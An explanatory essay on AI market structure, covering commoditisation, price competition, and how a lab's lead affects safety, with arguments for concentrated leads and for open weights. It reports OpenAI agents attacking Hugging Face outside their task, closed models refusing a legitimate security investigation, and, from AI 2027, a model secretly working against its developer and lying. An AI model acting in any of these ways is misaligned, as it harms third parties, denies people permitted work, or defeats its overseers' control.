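# Commodity or concentrated: how the market structure of frontier AI affects who gains and how safely it is built

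## What it means for AI models to become a commodity

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever supplies it, such as wheat of a given grade or copper of a given purity. Whether AI models are becoming one has been an open question since May 2023, when a memo leaked in which a senior Google engineer argued that no significant barrier protected Google or OpenAI from new competitors. Vipra and Korinek discussed the memo in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) and disagreed. They expected the market for the very best models to tend towards monopoly. The answer affects who receives the economic gains from AI. It also affects safety, because a company under heavy competition has less time and money to spend on making its models safe.

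A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Models are commoditised when rival models become such close substitutes that buyers choose mainly on price. The market is concentrated when a few labs hold most of the frontier capability or most of the market. Commoditisation and concentration can occur together, though people often talk as if they were opposites. Two or three labs with equally good models make up a concentrated market, but they may still have to sell at commodity prices.

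### The layers of the industry and what a lab sells

The AI industry works in layers, each buying from the one below. The bottom layer is chips, especially the graphics processors that Nvidia designs. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Frontier labs train and run their models on rented computing power or their own. Software firms, and increasingly the labs, use the models to build applications such as coding assistants and tools that answer customers' complaints. Customers, at the top, pay for the applications or for direct use of a model.

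Competition differs greatly between layers of the AI industry, so the claim that AI is concentrated may be plainly true of chips but doubtful for models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processor market in 2023 at 90 per cent and the three largest cloud companies' combined share of the cloud market at 74 per cent. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

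A lab pays to train a model once, before selling any access to it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and such spending had been roughly tripling every year. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs little per use. The lab charges for inference by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a syllable. Developers buy tokens through an API, a connection that lets their software use the model.

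AI labs sell more than raw tokens. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, places the labs' other offerings above tokens: products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, then AI that works inside a company's own software and records, and at the top the "digital worker", an agent that works with a team and learns how the workplace runs. A customer might pay by the token for any of these, but the essay argues that what matters is the kind of value the customer is paying for. A buyer of raw tokens can change supplier easily, because routing software can send the same request to any supplier's model. Changing is much harder for a company whose assistant has built up a long memory of its documents and procedures. The switching cost, which is the money, time or accumulated data a customer would lose by changing supplier, rises with each step up from the bare model.

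### Why identical sellers earn nothing

The economic theory behind the commodity argument dates from 1883, when the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered sellers who compete by setting prices. Suppose two firms make the same product at the same unit cost, either could supply the whole market, and buyers see both prices. If one firm charges more than cost, the other can charge a cent less and take every customer. The first firm then has the same reason to undercut the second, and this continues until the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. At that price neither firm makes a profit, and neither can do better by changing its price. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because most people would expect it to take more than two sellers to eliminate profit.

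Few real markets behave like this, but Narayanan and Kapur argue that model inference meets the conditions unusually well. At least three labs make models that perform alike, and buyers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. The labs' costs are similar because new methods spread quickly among them. Each lab can serve customers almost anywhere, so none has the local monopoly that many railways once had. Collusion would probably fail because customers could switch to cheaper models from just behind the frontier.

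The case that AI models are becoming a commodity is weakest when computing power is short, because a lab with no spare capacity cannot take its rival's customers, however low its price. Narayanan and Kapur concede that tokens are arguably scarce now, but they expect the shortage to pass.

The sign of commoditisation is a shrinking gap between price and cost, which is much harder to observe from outside than price alone. More efficient models and chips can lower prices without reducing a lab's profit on each sale. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Buyers gained from that, but the fall does not by itself show that models are becoming a commodity.

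### Who keeps the value of a ten-dollar task

Suppose having a particular model check a contract is worth $10 to a buyer, and running the model costs the lab $1. The sale creates a surplus of $9, which is the value to the buyer minus the cost to the lab. The surplus stays at $9 in each of the cases below, and only its split between buyer and lab changes.

If a lab has no rival and can charge the buyer the task's full value, it sets a price of $10 and keeps the $9 above its $1 cost. If a second lab arrives with an identical model, Bertrand's undercutting brings the price down to $1 and the buyer keeps the $9. If the second lab's model is instead somewhat worse, so that the task is worth only $8 when that model does it, the second lab will still go as low as $1 to win the sale. That would leave the buyer $7 better off. The leader has to at least match that $7, so it can charge up to $3 and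 earn $2.

That $2 is the leader's rent, or profit above what a supplier needs to stay in business. The leader earns it because rivals cannot match its quality, and it equals the leader's advantage in quality, $10 less $8. More generally, suppose the buyer values the leader's work at *v*₁ and the rival's at *v*₂, and both labs have unit cost *c*. At the leader's highest price *p*, the buyer is indifferent between the leader and a rival selling at cost, so *v*₁ − *p* = *v*₂ − *c*, which gives *p* − *c* = *v*₁ − *v*₂.

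This is a general principle in business strategy. Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value‐based Business Strategy*, use the concept of a firm's "added value", which is the value that everyone in the market creates together minus what the others could create without that firm. Under certain conditions, a firm can capture no more than its added value. The buyer and labs create $9 with the leader and would create $7 without it, so the leader's added value is $2. Each of two identical labs has an added value of zero, because the other would serve the buyer just as well.

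A lab does not earn more simply because models improve. If both models improve until the task is worth $20 to the buyer when done by the leader's model and $18 when done by the rival's, the leader still earns a rent of $2, while the buyer's gain rises to $17. The leader would keep that rent even if fifty more labs reached the rival's level, but would lose it if one lab matched its own.

A rival can put pressure on a leader's prices even if it doesn't hope to profit from its own model. Meta gave away its Llama models as open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Korinek and Vipra observed that competition had in effect pushed the price of these models to zero. Any company with chips can offer an open-weight model for little more than the cost of running it, and a leader has to compete with that price.

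Buyers use models for many tasks, and the gap between models varies by task. For a routine letter, the leading model may be worth no more than a weaker one, so its developer earns nothing extra. For a hard piece of engineering, the weaker model may be useless, which gives the leading developer a monopoly on that task. This would explain why prices are still far apart. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists prices on 17 July 2026 ranging from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook points out that the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task, since failed attempts also cost money. Even so, a nearly twelvefold spread is hard to reconcile with a market in identical goods.

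Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares AI pricing to car model years, with last year's abilities becoming cheap while the newest stay expensive. By this comparison, each level of ability becomes a commodity some time after the first lab reaches it. The delay can be short. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in which Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese lab Moonshot all released cheaper competitors to the leading American models.

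The example has so far left out the cost of training. Two identical labs that sell at $1 per task cover the cost of running their models but recover none of what they spent on training. The leader can put its $2 per task towards that cost, so it has to sell 65 million tasks to recover a $130 million training run, and it has to do so before another lab catches up. Strictly, only what it earns after that is rent. Vipra and Korinek had this cost structure in mind in 2023 when they predicted few suppliers at the frontier and intense competition behind it. With these costs, a newcomer has to sell on a very large scale before its average cost falls to that of the incumbents. If they were right, commodity pricing among many frontier labs would tend not to last, because labs that could not recover their training costs would drop out.

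### The number of labs, the distance between them and the share they keep

A lead is the gap in capability between one developer and the next, measured in months or in points on a named index. It is separate from the number of labs, since a concentrated market of three equally capable labs has no leader, and one lab can be far ahead even in a market with fifty others. The share of value that labs keep is a third quantity, because it depends on switching costs as well as on the lead.

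The market's early history shows that a company can keep its commercial lead after losing most of its lead in capability. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and at the end of that year OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69 per cent of the market for generative AI. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between two answers. The top two models were 37 points apart, so users would prefer the leader's answer about 55 times in 100. Korinek and Vipra judged the pricing to be "close to Bertrand competition", but OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue.

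The value of a lead depends on how easily customers can switch to a later model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical treatment of competing labs, represents this with one number, κ. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, against any one rival, by *e* to the power κ. If κ is zero, arriving first is worth nothing. For illustration, a six-month lead gives odds of about 1.8 to 1 if κ is 0.1, and about 20 to 1 if κ is 0.5. When customers can switch easily, κ is low and even a long lead is worth little.

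### Why the same lead matters for safety

A lab's safety margin is the time, computing power and restraint it puts into making a model safe before releasing it or building the next one. Testing a finished model delays its sale, and safety experiments use chips that could be training its successor. A lab's lead over its rivals determines how much of this work it can do before one of them overtakes it.

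In the contract-checking example, suppose the leader holds back its next model for testing while the rival's model gains 50 cents in value each month. The $2 lead would last four months. If the leader spends two of them testing, it is still ahead, but its lead shrinks to $1 and its rent halves. A lab that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses, and commodity prices leave it little money for safety work.

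A lab with a lead can be more cautious without losing its position, but it may prefer to take the profit or pull further ahead. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that competitive pressure might lead companies to release products sooner and invest less in safety research, and that concentration might let them take fuller account of the risks. They also warned that if the whole economy came to rely on one model or a few, it would share those models' weaknesses.

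A lead also doesn't protect a lab from other labs' mistakes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, so a careful leader is still at risk from a careless follower. A lab that slows down alone also gives up part of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing as treating slowing down as a job for the whole industry.

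People who agree on this still disagree about what to aim for. Some want a few labs to keep a clear lead, because they think only a lab with money and time to spare can be careful. Others want capable models to be available to everyone at close to cost, so that buyers keep most of the surplus and no company gains power over the rest. A third group thinks the number of labs matters less than having limits that bind all competing labs at once, so that no lab falls behind by being careful.

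## The case for a few labs with a clear lead

People who want a few labs to stay well ahead of the rest are mostly worried about AI more powerful than today's. OpenAI uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence would surpass people at almost every mental task. Alignment is the work of making such systems pursue the goals that people intend, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Supporters of a clear lead argue that developers in a close race will not take the time to learn how.

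### From the danger to the need for a lead

The argument begins with the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if its developers hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a recent warning sign. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

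*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why customers may not repay a lab for the time and money it spends preventing such failures. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and a failure may hurt people who never bought the product. A company has the most to lose by being careful when there is a large reward for arriving first.

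A developer with a lead can slow down to work on safety and still stay in front. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model of an AI race around a similar idea.

Supporters of this position also want there to be few capable developers. A government can place inspectors in three labs more easily than in fifty, and spies have fewer targets. Agreement is also easier between two labs, which need to trust only each other, than among ten, which form 45 pairs, because distrust within any pair could wreck a deal. Safety research also needs money, and a lab that earns extra profit from a better model has more to spend on it.

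### Two labs that set out to lead

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It thought it had to be at the cutting edge itself because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. But it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

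Keeping this promise would create a lead where there was none, because the project in front would gain OpenAI's help and no longer have to fear that OpenAI might overtake it. The lead would give that project more time only if no third lab were close behind. Under the Charter, OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how near it is to success.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (2026), which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published that April, left the promise out. Altman opposed a future in which a "small handful of companies" holds power through superintelligence, and he wanted as many people as possible to have general AI. He still expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further. This commitment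 is weaker because OpenAI would not have to give up its own project.

Anthropic had another reason for building frontier models itself. As Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), many developers would be able to build powerful AI, so how dangerous it was depended on how they built it. A careful company could publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and its care could attract staff, which would push rivals to copy it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

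This argument supports a long lead less than it may seem to. Amodei says he does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic influences its rivals by competing with them for staff and customers, so they must be close enough to compete. Amodei thinks Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

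That is a chief executive's view of his own company, and not everyone there shared it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving because he saw OpenAI and Anthropic racing to build systems that might be impossible to control. He thought neither company was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd, and people at the labs were asking for restraint across the industry.

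### A lead over China and a lead over the lab next door

Amodei has also argued that the United States and its allies should have a lead over China. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to matching American models at a lower cost. By his estimate, DeepSeek's model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

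Several American companies would have the chips, and Amodei thought only export controls could keep China from getting them. If China got them anyway, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses of AI. If China did not get them, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, with the most powerful models only in the US and allied countries. The US and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

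This is an argument about military power. It gives no reason to think that the leaders would be careful, and Amodei's unipolar world still contains several American companies that may be racing each other. Suppose the best American lab is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If it pauses for three months while the others carry on, it ends up two months behind its American rival, but the country's lead shrinks only from twelve months to eleven. Both American labs would have to pause for the country to use three months of its lead for caution.

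Amodei has kept to the national argument since then. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that nobody should help its AI industry during the critical period (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic made the same case in two scenarios for 2028. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company asked for tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

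By September, Amodei had changed his view of speed and wanted the labs to slow down together in a way that would preserve the American lead. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. With current models, he believed, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of lead is more useful late in the race than early, and a developer that slows down too soon wastes its lead.

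Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, combined the military and safety arguments in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay with a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. His military example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought superintelligence might compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved fast enough, even a lead of a few months might be decisive.

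Aschenbrenner wanted democracies to have a "healthy lead" so that they could "cash in" parts of it for safety, perhaps by delaying six months at a critical moment or by moving a large share of their computing power from improving models to aligning them. A country two years ahead could delay six months and still lead by eighteen. If its lead were only two months, the same delay would leave it four months behind, and he expected it to race instead.

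He thought a safety treaty was unrealistic while the race was close, because each side would gain too much by breaking it. He argued that the US should first get clearly ahead and then use its position to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He cited the precedent of nuclear technology, where the US offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for an agreement not to spread the weapons.

If falling a few months behind could mean permanent defeat, as Aschenbrenner believes, then giving up a few months of lead is also a very serious loss, so his plan makes sense only if the lead is much longer than the delay.

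### One project for the whole country

A government could end the race between its own labs by merging them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Aschenbrenner thought a government project was inevitable and wanted it to have a sane chain of command and the backing of a coalition of democracies.

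A single project can pause without losing to a domestic rival. But its leaders would have to want to, and the commission proposed its programme in order to race. Merging the labs also puts their secrets in one place, which makes them easier to protect but gives thieves more to gain from a single break-in.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction, gives the most detailed account of a leader using its lead to slow down. The story follows an American company called OpenBrain, whose newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese project DeepCent, which has stolen an earlier model, is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government joins the company's leaders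 on an oversight committee. The story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on.

In the slower ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who help catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent starts to catch up. The president then uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent, which makes up for the time it lost by being cautious.

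The story shows how a lead could allow more work on safety, but it isn't evidence that this would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first because they found it the most plausible. They then worked out how people might stay in control from the same starting point, and they call the result "not a recommendation". Even in this second ending, according to the summary on the *AI 2027* website, a few company leaders and officials control the superintelligence and gain power over the fate of humanity.

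The group's actual recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, does not depend on one country's lead. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Whether a leader would know it was ahead, and use the time

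A lead allows a lab to be cautious only if the lab knows it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they can count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A lab can compare its rivals' released models, but not the ones they are keeping back. A leader that wrongly believes the race is level will hurry as much as if it were. This problem mostly doesn't arise in *AI 2027*, because the American and Chinese governments both know that the gap is about two months, China with the help of a spy.

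The leader also has to choose to use its lead for safety rather than for something else. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders hear the safety team's warning and keep going, because a pause could give China the lead. The decision changes only after a leak, public anger and government intervention, and the committee would have tied if one member had voted differently. Amodei would answer that some companies do choose safety, and would cite Anthropic's record as evidence.

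Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American push for a lead could provoke the race it is meant to win. They warn that such a race could end with China ahead, in war, or with people losing control of AI. *The Leopold Model* contains a similar objection to Aschenbrenner, that he never asks whether his own way of thinking is causing the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the US should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

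Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers have found ways to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei doubted that scarcity had driven DeepSeek's innovations, since the company reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American lab. He also thought that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it hard to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

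Aschenbrenner can answer the charge of provocation by arguing that China will race whatever the US does, once its leaders see AI's abilities and revenues growing. If so, American restraint would gain nothing unless China slowed down too. This disagreement about China's intentions matters more than any other to the national version of the argument, and neither side can settle it by reasoning about leads.

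Amodei adds that he wants to deny China military dominance while letting everyone share AI's benefits in science and medicine. That offer may not satisfy China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept any slowdown that puts it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A lead may also make the leader less willing to bargain. In *AI 2027*, China, which is behind, wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

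### What has to be true

The case for a lead depends on arriving first being very valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and enter a market they understand. If that holds for AI, a developer loses little by being careful, even without a lead. The military version of the case requires a much larger advantage from arriving first. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it.

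A lead also helps only if the developer that holds it is more careful than the ones behind, and only if the lead survives theft and imitation. Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, and he warned that a less cautious thief might then go faster than the lab it stole from.

Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall behind. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?*, a forum discussion of his predictions, judges this forecast wrong because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were only about three to six months behind the frontier. Other commenters dispute that judgment. But if the estimate is right, the six-month delay he had in mind would use up the whole lead.

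## The case for models that anyone can obtain

Many people want open models that trail the leading labs by only a few months, even though such models leave those labs little time to be careful. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The government was then considering limits on Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. About 25 companies signed the letter at first, and by 3 August the signatories numbered more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign but replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*.

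Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Closed labs have the opposite interest. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" in model revenue, of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they do make the number of signatures weak evidence for the letter's position.

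### Three kinds of wide availability

Models can become widely available if a developer publishes the weights, if several labs sell competing closed models, or if a single lab sells access cheaply to everyone. People often argue for one of these arrangements by citing the benefits of another.

| | Open weights | Several closed competitors | Cheap access to one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the price down | Any company with chips can run the model | Labs undercut one another | The supplier's own choice, or a regulator |
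| Can a user lose access? | Not to a copy already downloaded | Only if every suitable lab refuses | Yes, if the supplier refuses |
| Can outsiders study the weights? | Yes | Only with a lab's permission | Only with the lab's permission |
| Can the developer withdraw a dangerous model? | No | Yes | Yes |

The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that anyone with the weights and a modest budget can also remove the safeguards.

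### What competition does for buyers

In the contract-checking example, competition moved the $9 surplus from the lab to the buyer. It can also create surplus. A lab without rivals that charges everyone $10 loses a customer who values the check at only $4. That customer would gain $3 if the price fell to the $1 running cost. Open weights could lower the price that far, as could several closed labs with spare chips.

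Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), an essay for the Civitas Institute, that competition can make models safer as well as cheaper. If two labs offered equally capable models, a company choosing between them and its insurers would consider which was less likely to cause an expensive accident, and labs would make money by being safe if enough customers chose this way. He suggests that executives may be slower to adopt Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason.

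For this to work, customers must know how risky each model is and be able to choose among models that differ in safety, price and ability. Frazier thinks customers are becoming better informed, partly because a California law, SB 53, makes labs disclose safety information. But he thinks they have too little choice, because OpenAI has about 60 per cent of the consumer market. He wants governments to open up datasets, support shared research and build public computing centres so that new labs can enter the market.

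Askell and colleagues' doubts about whether customers reward safety apply here. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that might leak its accounts, but it gains much less by choosing the model least able to help a stranger build a weapon. Frazier's mechanism should therefore work better for accidents that harm the customer than for catastrophes. He accepts that many frontier labs may make loss of control or weight theft more likely, but he prefers that risk to the stagnation he expects from concentration.

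Frazier's main historical example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph. It charged 38 cents for ten words when twenty words cost 25 cents in England. He credits European competition for the difference. But the British government had bought out the private telegraph companies in 1870, and the Post Office ran the service as a monopoly, so the example is better evidence for public provision than for competition.

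### Who decides what people may do with AI

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to concentration even when the people running the labs mean well. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier" where a few private companies decide who may work on the best models and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski was most troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

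A closed lab can refuse a customer even if it has behaved well and charges low prices. Customers would have more protection with several closed labs, but each lab would have the same reason to refuse someone who was training a rival model.

Konwinski compares AI to the internet, which telecom and computing companies had every incentive to make a closed system. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf, who helped develop its protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web, made choices that let anyone build on it. But while anyone could write software that followed the internet's protocols, a new frontier model costs billions of dollars by Konwinski's account.

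He therefore proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists could do frontier work without joining a private lab. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest labs, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas the labs overlook. He takes the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and does not want openness regardless of the risks.

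The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued for open AI earlier, in a June 2023 essay. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted big AI companies to build as aggressively as they could and open-source AI to spread without barriers. He opposed any government protection of the big companies based on claims of AI risk that he considered false. He was much less worried than Konwinski about the labs' own power, and feared instead that regulators would shut out their competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and it signed the 2026 letter.

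### Whether outsiders can find and repair faults

Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible. The Next Web reports his view that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers. Zhipu gives away its GLM-5.2 model, and its models have spread around the world because they are free, so Tang has a commercial reason to hold this view.

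The American letter makes a similar argument, comparing open models to open-source software, whose flaws many programmers can find and fix. The comparison only partly works, because programmers can read source code, but nobody can simply read off the meaning of the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Outsiders learn about a model mostly by experimenting on it. If they have the weights, they can examine its internal activity or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive.

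Openness helps more with finding a model's flaws than with getting rid of them. Someone who finds a flaw in an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone delete the old one, whereas a closed lab can correct its model for every customer at once.

### Many defenders or a few gatekeepers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it occurs.

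In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, since its methods are well known and training keeps getting cheaper. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to control more and more, from open weights to API access and perhaps research. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. If a leak or a cheaper training method then made the restrictions ineffective, a society that had relied on them would have little other protection.

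Narayanan and Kapoor, like Vipra and Korinek, worry about reliance on too few models. They compare the resulting shared weaknesses to those that let worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite software that finds security flaws as a precedent for sharing dangerous tools. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash, have long outperformed people at finding these flaws. Anyone can download them, and defenders have benefited more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could follow the same pattern, but they don't expect a smooth transition, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

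Hugging Face encountered the problem when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted a model to analyse records full of real attack commands, but the closed models they tried blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no sensitive data left the company.

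This is one case, and a closed lab could have solved the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories have called on labs to provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The need to equip defenders is an argument for wide access, and it favours open weights in particular when a lab might refuse a defender or when a defender can't send its data to a lab.

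Resilience also takes work that governments have mostly not done. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it requires legislation, money and coordination between agencies, which the US government is not known for doing well. If the government does not improve, releasing a powerful model could give attackers a new tool while a hospital's defences stay as they are. Delaying the release by even a few months would then be valuable, provided defenders used the time to prepare.

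### Dependence on foreign suppliers

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites this as a warning to middle powers, which are countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI, such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states.

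Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that security experts protested that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. A second American supplier would have helped foreign customers only if the government had not restricted it too. If the model's weights had been open, those customers would have kept any copy they had downloaded. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national model, and a Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that sovereignty means owning the adaptation of a model.

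Open weights don't remove a country's dependence on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

Europeans disagree about how much dependence to accept. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) opposes proposals to combine Europe's industrial strengths with American frontier models. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she calls this a recipe for further capture.

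### A shared model behind the frontier

In May 2026 the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo proposed, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, that middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model and keep it one or two tiers behind the frontier. They expect most of AI's value to go to chipmakers and to the organisations that use the models, as long as the labs keep competing. The shared model would be insurance in case a government rationed access to the best models or one supplier tried to lock in the market.

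A model that anyone can obtain could save buyers money even if hardly anyone used it. Suppose one lab has outlasted its rivals and could charge $10 to check a contract, which is all the check is worth to the buyer. The lab's model costs $1 to run. If buyers could instead run a shared model for $1 and get a check worth $7, the lab could charge at most $4, which is its running cost plus its $3 advantage in quality.

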